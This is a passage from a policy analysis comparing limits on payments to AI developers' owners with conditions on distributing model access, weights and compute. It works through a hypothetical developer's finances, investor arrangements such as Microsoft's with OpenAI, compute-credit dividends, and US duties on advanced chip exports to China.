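| What moves | Money | Model access, weights or computing power |
| Who is restrained | The company and its owners | The supplier and outside recipients |
| Harm it addresses | Insolvency, underinvestment, concentrated wealth | Misuse, theft, a rival's growing power |
| Legal basis | Banking law, public contracts, investor agreements | Export law, AI statutes, terms of use |
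| What the regulator must observe | Accounts and payments to owners | Who receives what, where, and sometimes for what purpose |
| Typical avoidance | Inflated fees, loans or salaries for owners | Front companies, resellers, split orders |
| Reversing a breach | Often possible, since the company can recover or replace the money | Possible for an open account, but not for copied weights or answers already given |

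Limits on payments to owners are much easier for a regulator to enforce than limits on distributing model access, weights or computing power. Companies already keep audited accounts, and a payment to an owner also appears in the owner's records. The hard part is deciding what a payment was for. If a developer pays a shareholder $100 million for consulting, the regulator has to judge whether the advice was worth that much.

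Recovering a payment can also be difficult. A company that has bought back shares on a stock exchange can't realistically get the money back from thousands of anonymous sellers. But it can replace the cash by issuing new shares, because any dollar can substitute for another. A developer has no equivalent remedy after its weights leak.

### One developer under each rule

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, $8 billion of it from foreign customers. It spends $16 billion and makes a profit of $4 billion, ignoring tax. It pays three quarters of the profit to its owners and keeps the rest. A government then either limits payouts to 20% of profit or caps foreign sales at half their current level. Serving customers costs 40 cents for each dollar of sales, so losing $4 billion in revenue saves $1.6 billion.

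| Billions of dollars | No rule | Payout limit | Cap on foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign revenue | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total revenue | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Costs | 16 | 16 | 14.4 |
| Profit | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Paid to owners | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Kept by the company | 1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Under the payout limit, the owners get $2.2 billion less in cash, but the money stays in a company they own. They lose mainly if they need it now or if the managers waste it. Foreign customers, whether a hospital in Porto or a spy, get the same answers from the model as before.

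The payout limit could still affect outsiders later. If a chip costs $60,000 including its share of the building, power and networking, the extra $2.2 billion would pay for about 37,000 chips. The developer could use them to train a stronger model and sell access to it. The Pentagon wants missile makers to reinvest this way, but a payout limit could speed up frontier AI when a government hopes to slow it down.

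The cap on foreign access costs the owners more than the payout limit does, even though they would receive a larger dividend, because the developer never earns the missing $2.4 billion of profit. Foreign customers lose half their use of the model, and rival developers abroad gain some of the lost business. Whether the spy loses anything depends on who gets the remaining half.

The developer also has less to spend on new computing power, since it keeps $0.4 billion instead of $1 billion. If it rented its chips on long contracts, however, its costs would stay at $16 billion and its profit would disappear, but it could use the idle chips for training.

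A government could also use a payout limit to enforce a distribution condition, for example by forbidding dividends until the developer passes an audit of how it guards its weights. Owners would then have a reason to support better security, and the company could pay for it with the money it kept. But a thief could still take the weights in the meantime, so the limit would suit gradual improvements better than emergencies.

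### Investors that also hold the model

Microsoft is an owner of OpenAI, its supplier and its customer. Its stake had fallen to about 24% by September 2026, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which became non-exclusive in April 2026, and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, according to Microsoft (2026). Different rules would catch the different transfers:

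| What passes between them | Would a payout limit catch it? | Would a distribution condition catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends, if OpenAI pays any | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Only if the limit covers contracts with owners | No |
| OpenAI's payments for Azure | Only any amount above a fair price | No, but a rule on computing power could cover the service itself |
| Model weights and the code to run them | No | Yes |
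| Azure customers' use of OpenAI's models | No | Yes |

OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft is hard to classify under a limit on payments to owners. OpenAI owes it whether or not it makes a profit, so it resembles an ordinary business expense, but it goes to a large shareholder. Microsoft received about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, but the companies have not disclosed how much of that was revenue share and how much was payment for Azure. A regulator would need that breakdown before it could apply any limit.

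Microsoft's shares in OpenAI should not affect its access to the model weights. OpenAI's published terms (2025) treat the rights to model weights and code separately from the investment. Microsoft would presumably keep the license if it sold its shares, and it would still own part of OpenAI if the license ended. A condition on distributing weights should therefore treat an investor as an outside party. Otherwise, a company could get the weights by buying some shares.

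A deal between a company and its shareholder can also restrict who may receive or use a capability. The October 2025 terms allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that its earlier agreement with Microsoft had restricted this. The terms also limited the computing power for any models Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed.

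Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, rent it chips and sell access to Claude through their clouds. A ban on dividends would not change that access. Amazon and Google would have to help carry out an order about foreign users, like the one in June, because they hold the accounts of customers who use Claude through their clouds.

### Dividends in compute and compute for everyone

A developer could also distribute computing power to its shareholders, for example by issuing $1 billion in credits for chip time instead of a cash dividend. A limit that mentions only cash would not cover these credits. A well-drafted limit should count them, because the company gives up something valuable and its owners receive it. Section 815, for example, covers "any other capital distribution" as well as dividends.

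The credits also transfer computing power, so a distribution condition could apply to them too. A shareholder with 2% of the company would receive $20 million in credits, enough to run 761 H100s for a year at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. If that shareholder were a Chinese company using the chips in Norway, its use would slightly exceed the threshold of 758 in the November 2026 rule on remote compute. The data center could then need a US license before it received more advanced chips. A cash dividend of the same size would not have this effect, although the shareholder could spend the cash on renting chips.

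In a 2024 interview, Altman wondered whether everyone might one day receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. The recipients would not own the company, so a limit on payments to owners would not apply to them. Distribution conditions would apply, and resale would be the main difficulty. If eight billion people shared the equivalent of a million H100s, 8,000 people would share each chip. A buyer would need about six million people's shares to control 758 chips, but a broker could buy that many through an app. The scheme would therefore need checks on large buyers, though probably not on each person who received a share.

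### Washington's share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. In December Trump said the government would take 25% on sales of the more powerful H200. The government then turned this into a tariff through a January 2026 proclamation, which put a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips entering the United States. The duty applies to H200s bound for China because they have to enter the country for testing at a US laboratory, which the export rule requires.

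This detour probably has a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. A duty on imports is easier to defend, even if the chips are imported only to be exported again.

A payout limit would not cover this payment, because the government collects it as a condition of distribution, not as a shareholder. If customs valued an H200 at $30,000, the duty would be $7,500. Either NVIDIA would earn less or the Chinese buyer would pay more, but the buyer would get the same chip. The 50% ceiling on H200 exports limits how much computing power China can receive, while the duty reduces it only if some buyers find the chips too expensive. The duty may even weaken the export control, since a government that earns money on every chip has a reason to approve more of them.
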